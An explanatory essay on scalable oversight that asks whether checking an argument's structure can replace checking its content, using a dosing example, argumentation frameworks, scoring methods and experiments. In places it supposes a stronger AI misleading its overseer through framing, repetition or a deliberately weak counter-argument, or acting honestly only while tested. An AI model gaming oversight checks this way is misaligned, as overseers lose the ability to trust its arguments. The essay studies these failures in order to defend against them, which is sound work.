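# Can checking an argument's structure substitute for checking its content when overseeing stronger AI?

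## What does it mean to check an argument's structure but not its content?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a person or a weaker AI model can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at the task. The overseer has to decide whether to accept the stronger system's claims, often without being able to work out the answer alone or look it up. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that goes through hundreds of pages of company records, then reports for each law whether the company has broken it. An expert could confirm the report by reading all the records, but then there would be little point in having the model.

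The model can give its reasons, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that reading an argument one could not have produced does not settle whether to believe it. This problem is already practical. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence about such protocols comes from theory and experiments.

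One proposal is that the overseer should check an argument's structure, meaning how its claims are linked. This includes which claims the arguer infers from others, which evidence supports each claim, and which objections apply to which claims. An argument's content is what the individual claims say about the world and whether they are true. Proponents hope that an overseer who cannot judge the content can still judge the structure, and that this will be enough, or at least help.

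### A dosing argument

Suppose an AI has written a program that calculates drug doses for a children's hospital. It argues that the program is safe:

1. The program caps every dose at M milligrams per kilogram of body weight.
2. M is below the toxic level.
3. Staff always enter weights in kilograms.

So no child gets a toxic dose.

The three numbered claims are premises, which the argument uses without arguing for them. The move from the premises to the last line is the inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true.

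The dosing argument is valid once we add two unstated premises, that staff copy the number correctly from the scale and that they give no more than the program allows. Unstated premises are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* advises writing them out, since the argument depends on them as much as on the stated ones. Let *w* be a child's weight in kilograms, *r* the number in the weight field and T the toxic level in milligrams per kilogram. The program allows at most M × *r*. If staff enter kilograms, *r* equals *w*, so the child gets at most M × *w*, which is less than T × *w* because M is less than T.

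If a nurse enters one weight in pounds, the number in the field is about 2.2 times what it should be, and so is the cap. With M at 10 and T at 15, a child of 25 pounds (11.3 kg) may receive 250 mg, or 22 mg per kilogram. The reasoning is still valid, but the argument is no longer sound, and this child can get a toxic dose.

*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013) describes a real case in which a 17-month-old girl's weight of 25 pounds was recorded at the hospital as 25 kilograms. The prescribing software multiplied correctly, but because the weight was wrong, she received 225 mg of an antibiotic per dose instead of 113 mg. She had four of these doses before her mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers. She suffered no serious harm. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports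 of weight-related errors from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them.

In one of those reports, a second check of the structure failed to catch a wrong premise. A physician entered a patient's weight as 160 kilograms instead of 160 pounds. The pharmacy calculated the dose of a clot-dissolving drug from that figure, and the nurses then verified the dose using the same figure. The patient bled and needed intubation. The nurses had correctly confirmed that the dose followed from the recorded weight, but the recorded weight was wrong.

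A valid argument is easy to build, even from absurd premises. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time-travel device. The conclusion that every toaster is a time-travel device follows from them, so the argument is valid. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so an overseer who finds a flaw learns only that the argument doesn't support its conclusion. For example, a hospital could mix up its units every day and never poison a child if M happened to be low enough.

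### The parties to a check

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful party tries to convince a weaker one. The powerful party is the prover, here the stronger AI, which makes a claim and argues for it but is not assumed to be honest. The weaker party is the verifier, which checks the claim by following fixed rules about what to ask, what to compare and when to accept. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as two powerful AI systems arguing over whether an output is correct while a human judges. A judge has more latitude than a verifier and decides whom to believe after listening to the arguments.

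An oracle is a source that one can question but not inspect. Guan and colleagues use the term for human judgement and outside databases. In the dosing argument, a ward nurse is an oracle if the verifier can ask, "Is this child's weight in kilograms?" but must accept the answer without checking it. The verifier can't deduce the answer by logic alone and has to ask.

The most important error to avoid is false acceptance, where the overseer accepts a false claim. Computer scientists call a protocol "sound" if false acceptance is improbable whatever the prover does. Soundness means something different for arguments, so "false acceptance" is the clearer term. An overseer could avoid false acceptance by rejecting everything, so a useful protocol must also accept true claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that each added check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but also makes a true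 claim more likely to be rejected, because an honest prover may answer badly or a tired human may misread the answer.

### Three structural checks

Philosophers who study everyday argument have long distinguished whether an argument's premises are acceptable from whether they support its conclusion. Hansen, in *Are There Methods of Informal Logic?*, calls judgements of the second kind "illative" and thinks logicians should confine themselves to them. Judging a premise from economics takes an economist, and logicians have no method of their own for doing it. The proposal relies on this division of labour. But "checking the structure" covers at least three different activities, and some require more subject knowledge than others.

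The inference check tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It requires the least knowledge of the subject. Someone who had never heard of toxicity could confirm the algebra above, and a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, could do it mechanically. The check does require knowledge of logic, and Hansen guesses that it takes six months to a year to get comfortable with the standard modern system.

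But checking structure still requires subject knowledge when the argument is in ordinary language and someone has to work out its form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "Tony is a ferocious tiger" with "Clinton is a lame duck". The two sentences have the same grammar, but only the first implies that its subject is an animal of the kind named. Similarly, "dose" in the first premise of the dosing argument may mean a single dose, while the toxic level in the second may be a limit on the amount taken in a day. If so, the argument is invalid, because three permitted doses could add up to a toxic amount. A logician might well use the same letter for both amounts and miss the problem, which a pharmacist would ask about at once.

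Most premises outside mathematics rest on evidence rather than proof. For these, the overseer can do a support check, which means judging whether the evidence would support the claim if it is as the prover describes. Suppose the AI backs its third premise with an audit of 2,000 patient records, all of which label the weight "kg". The overseer can accept the audit and still see that it is the wrong evidence, because the form prints the label, and the toddler's record in Bokser's case also gave her weight in kilograms. But the overseer needs some idea of how a weight gets from the scale into the record to see this.

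Better evidence would be a random sample of 2,000 children whom staff weighed again, with no mismatch found. Judging that evidence takes general statistics rather than knowledge of hospitals. A clean sample of that size is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with an error in about one entry in 700, so it supports "almost always" but not the "always" that the premise claims. The support check therefore takes a moderate amount of subject knowledge, and how much depends on the evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, so a prover might mislead an overseer in this check without making a false statement.

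The objection check tests whether the argument survives challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Johnson, one of the founders of informal logic, holds that premises offered in support of a conclusion are only the core of an argument, and that a full argument also deals with objections and rival views. Zhang and colleagues write that a verifier can question a premise, ask for support for an inference, propose a counterexample, or ask for a test that can be run.

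Anyone can note which objections in such an exchange have had a reply, but raising the right objection takes knowledge of the subject. People who have worked with American scales would think to ask, "What if a nurse types pounds?" If nobody in the exchange has that knowledge, the argument survives, but this is very little evidence that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, no matter how the prover answered.

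Their simulations suggest that the challenger's knowledge matters a lot. One AI model, the prover, answered hard multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, and a weaker model, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, could accept, reject or challenge them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, counting only cases in which the prover never changed its answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, so although it could still object, its acceptance no longer favoured right answers. One explanation they suggest is that Haiku challenged only the claims it partly understood. No human took part, and other pairs of models did better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5 on the same exam, acceptance still favoured right answers. The result is therefore a warning about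 weak challengers, and doesn't show that challenging fails in general.

### Why the idea appeals, and two versions of it

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) repeats an analogy from the early literature on debate. Finding true or false values for the variables in a long logical formula that make the whole formula true may take an enormous search, but if the AI supplies the values, the overseer only has to plug them in. The analogy works well for mathematics, but it makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Everything that bears on the formula is on the page, whereas the dosing argument depends on what people do at a weighing scale.

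There are reasons to hope that some of this advantage carries over. A long argument may rest on only a few premises. Its steps may be small enough for people to judge each one on its own, which is the idea behind argument networks. Rules of inference are also general, so someone who can check the toaster argument can check one about tax law or protein folding. Zhang and colleagues add a point from psychology, that people tend to be better at evaluating other people's arguments than their own.

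The first of these hopes needs qualifying, because a short list of premises can still be a lot to check. The dosing argument states only three premises, but the third covers every weight that anyone on the staff will ever enter. A prover can always shorten its list of premises by putting more claims into each one.

In the strong version of the proposal, an overseer who has confirmed that an argument is well structured may accept its conclusion without checking whether its premises are true. This can't work if the overseer checks only the inferences, because the toaster argument would pass. It could work only if other checks make false premises unlikely to survive, for example because a capable opponent would have found a false premise and had a strong incentive to point it out.

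The weak version is that structure tells the overseer which content to check. Hardly anyone can answer the whole question "Is this program safe?", but the argument divides it into separate questions for a programmer, a pharmacologist and whoever runs the wards. It also shows how wrong each answer can be before the conclusion fails. Entering a weight in pounds multiplies the cap by 2.2, so a hospital that sets M below about 45% of the toxic level T is protected against that mistake, and its overseer can check something else. With M at 10 and T at 15, the hospital doesn't have that protection, so the overseer should check the third premise.

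Sometimes the content is easy to check. Bokser recommends software that compares each weight with a growth chart as the nurse enters it. Only about 2% of girls of 17 months weigh more than 12.9 kg, so an entry of 25 would have set off a warning. This is a content check, though a crude one, because it uses a fact about children that isn't in the argument. The method works much less well for adults. The Emergency Nurses Association reports in its draft statement *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms* (2025) that many record systems raise no alert when a weight in pounds would also be plausible in kilograms. It cites a 2022 survey in which fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adults' weights in kilograms only. A weight of 160 is believable in either unit, so somebody has to reweigh the patient to find out which one it is.

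## What can be concluded from the pattern of support and attack alone?

An overseer who cannot check a claim, such as a patient's weight, can still see which objections have had a reply. Formal argumentation, a branch of AI research, studies what follows from that record. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed the model that most later work builds on. In this model an argument's role is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments", so what it says about the world has no effect. The model leaves out more content than any other structural check, which makes it useful for seeing what structure can do alone.

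### Dung's argumentation frameworks

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. It can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Take an invented dispute over a drug trial:

- *a*: The drug works, because patients who took it recovered sooner than patients who took a dummy pill.
- *b*: That comparison is unreliable, because the patients knew which pill they were taking.
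- *c*: They could not have known, because the pills looked identical.
- *d*: The pills did not look identical, because a photograph shows a red one and a white one.
- *e*: The photograph shows a later batch, which the maker introduced because patients in the trial could taste which pill was which.

Each argument after *a* attacks the one before it. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by some member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its own members is admissible. Here {*b*, *d*} is conflict-free but not admissible, because *e* attacks *d* and neither member attacks *e*. The set {*c*, *e*} is admissible. An admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it.

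The grounded set is the most cautious choice. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S, and in a finite graph we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, so F(∅) = {*e*}.
2. *e* attacks *d*, the only attacker of *c*, so F({*e*}) = {*c*, *e*}.
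3. *c* attacks *b*, the only attacker of *a*, so F({*c*, *e*}) = {*a*, *c*, *e*}.
4. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded set is {*a*, *c*, *e*}.

By this calculation, the overseer should accept that the drug works. But *e* also includes the claim that patients could taste the difference, which is an objection to *c*, the claim that they could not have known. Suppose we add one arrow from *e* to *c*. The first step still gives {*e*}. Now *e* attacks *c*, the only attacker of *b*, so the second step gives {*b*, *e*}. Nothing in this set attacks *b*, so *a* has no defence and the calculation stops. The five sentences are the same as before, but the overseer should now accept the objection to the trial and reject the claim that the drug works.

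Both calculations are correct. They differ because somebody had to read *e* and decide what it objects to, which takes some understanding of drug trials. Even knowing that *x* and *y* conflict isn't enough, because *x* may attack *y*, *y* may attack *x*, or each may attack the other, and the grounded set is then {*x*}, {*y*} or empty, respectively. Baumann, Linsbichler and Woltran (2016), in *Verifiability of Argumentation Semantics*, use a case of this kind to show that the conflict-free sets alone don't determine the verdict.

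Ordinary readers often draw the arrows of support and attack differently. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, showed people dialogues in five stages and asked at each stage how far they agreed with the statements and how the statements were related. Participants saw relations that the experimenters had not intended, and some were sure that two statements were connected but unsure how. They also drew on their own knowledge, without always disclosing it. Polberg and Hunter call these results indicative, but the results bear on any scheme in which the overseer draws the graph.

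Some graphs don't settle which arguments to accept. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that appeared under Dung's title 25 years later, gives an example in which guidelines favour one drug and a recent trial favours another. The arguments for the two drugs attack each other. Some experts think the trial was too small and others think it was large enough, so these two arguments also attack each other. The argument that the trial was too small attacks the argument for the second drug as well. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty. Two of the three preferred sets include the argument for the guideline drug and the third includes the argument for its rival, so a doctor would settle the choice by looking at the trial itself.

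The method also favours whoever speaks last. Dung says his aim is to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In the drug dispute, *e* is in the grounded set because nobody has attacked it, whether or not any patient tasted a difference. An AI that can always think of another reply will often have the last word against a human overseer.

### How hard the calculation is

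*Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, by Dvořák and Dunne, lists checking whether an argument belongs to the grounded set as P-complete, so a computer can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of arguments. Checking whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly on every graph, but a prover can help by supplying an admissible set that contains the argument, which the overseer can check quickly. Checking whether an argument belongs to every preferred set is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most theorists believe makes it harder still, and nobody knows of a short certificate that a prover could offer for a "yes".

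Adding support between arguments can make even the cautious option, the grounded set, hard to compute. Under the definitions in *Non-flat ABA is an Instance of Bipolar Argumentation* (2023), deciding whether an argument is in a grounded set is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The problem is harder still for disputes that never end. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) reports a result of Andrews and San Mauro for infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers. A program can eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded set, but no program can always detect that an argument is not in it.

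None of this is much of an obstacle for disputes of the size people read. It is harder to build a graph that correctly shows which claims support or attack which others.

### What a consistent set of conclusions guarantees

Dung's model doesn't explain where attacks come from. ASPIC+ derives them from how each argument is built. According to the tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, an arguer starts from premises and applies two kinds of rule. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, as in a mathematical proof. A defeasible rule only creates a presumption, for example that what a witness reports is true.

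An opponent can attack an uncertain premise, the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or the use of such a rule in the case at hand. *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) illustrates the last kind of attack with the argument that an object is red because John says it looks red. Someone may reply that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but the way it looks is no longer a reason to think so. A strict inference cannot be attacked, so an opponent who disputes its conclusion has to attack the premises.

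A computer could have found the missing arrow if someone had written the drug dispute in this form, with "patients could taste the difference" as a separate statement and a rule linking taste to knowing which pill one has. But someone has to write that statement and rule, and the user of ASPIC+ also has to decide which premises cannot be attacked and which arguments are stronger than others, because an attack on a stronger argument fails. These are all decisions about content, made before the computer calculates anything.

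A careless choice of rules can produce absurd results. In an example from Caminada and Amgoud, John wears something that looks like a wedding ring, which is a defeasible reason to think he is married. He also often goes out late with his friends, which is a defeasible reason to think he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, he has a wife if he is married and has no wife if he is a bachelor. The arguments for "has a wife" and "has no wife" attack each other, so neither is in the grounded set. But neither "married" nor "bachelor" is the explicit negation of the other, so the system treats them as compatible and accepts that John is both.

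Caminada and Amgoud proposed "rationality postulates" to rule this out. *Rationality Postulates*, a later treatment, lists three:

- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Closure: whatever follows from accepted conclusions by strict rules is also an accepted conclusion.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

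The verdict on John satisfies only direct consistency. It can be repaired by adding the contrapositive of each strict rule, so that having a wife implies not being a bachelor and having none implies not being married. The arguments for "married" and "bachelor" then conflict, and the grounded set contains only the arguments for the ring and the late nights. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) shows that a general version of ASPIC+ satisfies the postulates under certain assumptions about the rules and preferences.

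This guarantees that the conclusions are consistent, but not that they are true. The toaster argument, for example, satisfies all three postulates. Twenty independent yes-or-no claims have over a million consistent combinations of answers, and only one is right. Consistency is still worth checking, because when two of a prover's claims contradict each other, even an overseer who knows nothing about the subject can tell that at least one is false. The check is probably better at catching mistakes than lies, since a capable prover that wants to deceive will try to keep its claims consistent.

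### Adding numbers to the graph

Most evidence is neither decisive nor worthless, so some methods give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use one such method, DF-QuAD, for graphs with both attack and support. Each argument starts with a base score, its strength before anyone has argued for or against it. The strengths *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ of all its attackers combine into one number:

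1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

The supporters' strengths combine in the same way, and an empty group counts as 0. If *b* is the base score, A the combined strength of the attackers and S that of the supporters, the final strength is:

- *b* − *b* × (A − S) if A is at least S
- *b* + (1 − *b*) × (S − A) if S is greater than A

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one attacker at 0.8 and one supporter at 0.6. The attacker is stronger by 0.2, so the claim scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If somebody rates the supporter at 0.9 instead, the supporter is stronger by 0.1, so the claim scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the overseer accepts anything above 0.5, that change of opinion about one argument changes the verdict from "false" to "true", although the graph is the same.

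The graph can also overstate a claim's strength without any change to the existing scores. If the supporter stays at 0.6 and a second one is added, also at 0.6, their combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This exceeds the attacker's 0.8, so the claim rises to 0.52. If the second supporter merely rewords the first, the claim has passed the threshold through repetition. To prevent this, somebody has to read the two supporters and notice that they make the same point.

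### Language models as arguers

Freedman and colleagues had a language model supply both the graph and the scores. The model wrote one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also wrote one for and one against each of those, which made seven arguments including the claim. The model then rated how compelling and truthful each argument was, and DF-QuAD computed the claim's final strength. A claim counted as "true" if its final strength was above 0.5.

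The test used three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false, adapted from questions about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical board exams. In some runs, the claim's base score was the model's own confidence in it. In others, it was a neutral 0.5, so that the outcome depended only on the arguments. The results below are for the shallower graph, next to the accuracy of asking the model how confident it was.

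| Model and claims | Confidence only | Confidence and arguments | Arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, medical | 82% | 83% | 74% |

Adding arguments to the model's confidence changed accuracy very little, with effects ranging from a four-point gain to a four-point loss across all the models. Removing the confidence lowered these two models' accuracy by seven to nine points. Most of what the method got right seems to have come from what the model already believed about the claim. Even the last column tests more than structure, because the model rated the truthfulness of the arguments.

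Freedman and colleagues argue that the main benefit, more than accuracy, is that a person can see which argument decided the answer and change its score. Ordinary written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but in their method a known formula computes the answer from the arguments and their scores. In one case, a user spotted a fallacy in an attacking argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from a wrong "false" to a correct "true". Freedman and colleagues also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. This gives an overseer control over the verdict, but an overseer who misjudges an argument can just as easily make a correct verdict wrong.

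The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. Later systems have mostly changed where the arguments come from. ArgRAG (2025) builds its graph from retrieved documents, and MArgE (2025) merges arguments from several models. Both may supply better arguments, but they still need scores for them.

In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can work out the graph for itself when it reads a debate. They took debates that people had turned into graphs and removed all the arrows, leaving a numbered list of arguments. They then asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with one they computed from the full graph using QuAD, a close relative of DF-QuAD, giving every argument a base score of 0.5.

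On 19 short debates from DebatePedia, a collection of arguments for and against proposals, the average rank correlation with QuAD was 0.11 under plain instructions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the instructions included three worked examples with step-by-step analysis. On longer debates, taken from the jury's deliberations in the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best average was 0.35. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the DebatePedia arguments without changing how they were related, the correlation for Llama 3 70B fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even with the worked examples.

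These correlations are hard to interpret, because with equal base scores QuAD ignores what the arguments say. A model that ranked an unanswered argument low because it was false would agree less with QuAD, even though an overseer would want that ranking. A second test avoids this problem by having the models list which arguments attack or support which. On DebatePedia, their F1 score, which combines the share of listed links that were right with the share of real links they found, was 0.31 without worked examples and 0.71 with three. Larger models ranked arguments better than smaller ones, so current models would probably do better at both tasks. Even a few errors could matter, though, since one missing arrow was enough to reverse the verdict on the drug trial.

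### Could the strength of evidence be a matter of form?

The scores would be less of a problem if the overseer could calculate them too. It could if there were a formal test of how strongly evidence supports a claim, as there is for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel tried to define in purely logical terms when an observation confirms a hypothesis. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains the best-known objection to such projects.

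Goodman invented the word "grue". Pick a date *t* in the future. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. Now compare two inferences:

- All emeralds examined so far are green, so all emeralds are green.
- All emeralds examined so far are grue, so all emeralds are grue.

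The two inferences have the same form, and the evidence in both is true. But they make incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after *t*, and only the first inference seems reasonable. If so, form alone can't distinguish good inductive inferences from bad ones.

Rudolf Carnap, who was developing a formal logic of induction, objected that "grue" is defined using a date and "green" isn't, so a formal rule could exclude words like "grue". Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise". Whether a word's definition needs a date therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a long record of use in past predictions. That record is a fact about the history of a language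 and can't be determined from the form of an inference.

An overseer faces the same difficulty when an AI system has behaved honestly in a thousand tests, all run before its release. The results fit "it is honest" and "it is honest until release" equally well. To prefer the first hypothesis, the overseer needs information about the system, such as whether it could tell it was being tested.

John Norton argues more generally in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that there are no universal rules of induction, and that facts specific to each field justify inferences from evidence. In his example, the inference from "some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C" to "all samples of bismuth do" is strong, while the inference from "some samples of wax melt at 91°C" to "all samples of wax do" is weak, though both have the same form. Samples of an element such as bismuth generally share a melting point,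 whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. If Norton is right, checking whether evidence supports a conclusion always requires some knowledge of the subject.

One objection to Norton is that the justifying facts need evidence too. We know only through further inductions that elements are uniform, those inductions need further facts, and the regress has no obvious end. Norton answers that facts in different areas support one another, like the stones of an arch. Another objection is that his examples don't count against formal logic, because the bismuth inference becomes valid if "all samples of an element melt at the same temperature" is added as a premise. It does, but the overseer must then judge the new premise, which is too strong as stated because some elements have solid forms with different melting points.

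The most developed formal account is Bayesianism, in which a person gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. Both emerald hypotheses predict that every emerald examined before *t* will look green, so this factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. After a thousand emeralds, someone who started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "green" still has those odds, and someone who started with even odds still has even odds. Under certain conditions, people with different starting points provably come to agree as evidence accumulates, but only if the evidence distinguishes the hypotheses, and no evidence before *t* does.

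Some Bayesians try to set the starting probabilities by a formal rule, such as giving more probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Such a rule favours "green" in ordinary programming languages but "grue" in a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, so Goodman's reply to Carnap applies again.

Colin Howson, a defender of Bayesianism, accepts in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that the starting probabilities come from outside the theory. He regards the laws of probability as a logic in which starting probabilities serve as premises do in a deductive argument, and it is no flaw in deductive logic that it doesn't supply its own premises. On this view, an overseer can formally check that a prover has updated its probabilities correctly on the evidence, even in a field she knows nothing about, but she still needs some reason to trust the starting probabilities.

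## Can people judge an argument one step at a time?

Argument graphs and scores both need somebody who understands the arguments, and a stronger AI's argument may be far too long for one person to read. But the steps could be divided among many people, each of whom might be able to judge a single step. If every step passed, the overseer would accept the conclusion, even though nobody had followed the whole argument.

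### Argument networks

Tor Økland Barstad has made the most explicit proposal of this kind. To get an overseer to accept a claim, an AI would have to present its case as an "argument network". Some nodes contain a premise, and a reviewer says whether she agrees with it. Other nodes contain an inference, and a reviewer says whether the conclusion follows from the listed premises. Nodes are linked when the conclusion of one is a premise in another.

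Reviewers judge each node in isolation. They get an explanation of its terms but don't need to know what the whole network argues for, and Barstad would prefer that they not know. He expects that a reviewer may sometimes need 30 to 60 minutes for one small step.

In the dosing argument, one reviewer might check the algebra and another the premise that staff always enter weights in kilograms. Isolating this premise doesn't make it easier to judge, since the reviewer still has to know what happens on the ward. A network therefore includes content checks, but it gives each reviewer only one thing to check.

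Reviewers can also endorse a general rule once and have a computer check any number of steps that use it, instead of judging every inference themselves. One of Barstad's examples is "X is an A, every A is a B, so X is a B", the rule behind the textbook argument that Socrates is mortal. He would allow only a short list of such rules, with fixed wording and no ties to a particular topic, so that the AI has little room for misleading phrasing.

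For most nodes, software would predict how various people would answer instead of asking them, and the AI's score would depend on the predictions. This saves a lot of human time and limits people's exposure to text by an AI that may be good at manipulating them. Developers can test such software by showing some nodes to real people and comparing their answers with the predictions. For safety, Barstad suggests starting with nodes that humans wrote, but then the test covers the predictions that matter least. He acknowledges that he is making a big assumption in expecting accurate prediction software to be available in time.

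A scoring function combines the predicted answers. It could give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool and deduct points for ambiguous terms or long lists of premises. It could also estimate how likely each node is to be wrong, delete nodes at random with those probabilities, and count how often the remaining nodes still support the conclusion. Two nodes that make the same point in different words should be deleted or kept together. Otherwise an AI could raise its score by repeating itself, as it could under DF-QuAD.

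### The wiggle-room test

Barstad would test a scoring function by having an AI build the best network it can for a claim, and then the best it can for the claim's negation. If both score high, the function has "wiggle room" and nobody should trust its scores. He would reward AIs for finding such pairs, so that people discover a bad scoring function before they rely on it.

The test is stricter than the consistency postulates, which apply only to the conclusions accepted from one set of arguments. Barstad requires that, among all the networks an AI could build, no two high-scoring ones contradict each other.

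Passing this test is necessary, because if a claim and its negation can both score highly, a false claim can score highly. But passing doesn't show that the high-scoring claims are true, as Barstad agrees. For example, a scoring function could give full marks to any conclusion its designer likes and zero to everything else. If the designer's opinions are consistent, the function has no wiggle room, but its scores reflect only those opinions.

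Barstad would guard against this by requiring the scoring function to be short, to use only general questions about a node, such as whether a term is ambiguous, and to have no access to the network's topic. A short function has no space for a list of favoured conclusions. He compares rigging a function to making a bowl that is watertight except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder than making one that is always watertight. As a further check, AIs would look for two permitted scoring functions that each have no wiggle room but support opposite conclusions.

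These limits don't help if the reviewers themselves are wrong. Suppose they all wrongly believe that hospital staff always enter weights in kilograms. A network for "the program is safe" then gets a high score. A network for "the program is not safe" needs the premise that staff enter some weights in pounds, which the reviewers reject. There is no wiggle room, and every permitted scoring function gives the same false answer. Barstad would also compare the networks' conclusions with facts that are easy to check, such as the output of a piece of code. That would expose reviewers who are bad at judging code, but probably not reviewers who are wrong about hospitals.

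The test also assumes that the AI tries equally hard on both sides. An AI that wanted people to trust a program could write a weak network for the claim that the program is unsafe. Barstad leaves open how to prevent this. He also expects that rules strict enough to remove wiggle room would leave fewer claims that anyone can argue for. He thinks the rules might work for mathematics and computer science but not for much else.

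### Ought's film-review experiment

Barstad's scheme is a design for future systems, but one of its main assumptions is that people can judge a step of an argument without seeing the rest. Ought, a research organisation, tested this assumption in an experiment published in 2020.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a "claim tree" in support of the claim, whether or not it was true. In the largest trees, of depth 2, several subclaims supported the main claim, and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert tried to rebut each step using only other quotes from the review.

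The judges never saw the review, and each saw only one step of a tree. Some judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all its subclaims were true, which is an inference check that allows for degrees. Others judged how likely a subclaim was given its quotes, which is a support check. At least four people judged each step. If any step failed, Ought counted the whole tree as rejected.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 with a true claim and 25 with a false one. To see whether people could guess the answers, Ought also showed them the claims without any argument. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so anything the judges later got right came from the arguments.

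Judges gave different estimates for the same step, so Ought needed a rule for when a step passes. It sorted the judges' estimates and passed the step if the one at a chosen percentile exceeded a threshold. The 1st percentile is close to the most sceptical judge's estimate, and the 50th is the median. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

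| Trees | A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 (quotes only) | 30th percentile is above 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 1st percentile is above 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 25th percentile is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50th percentile is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

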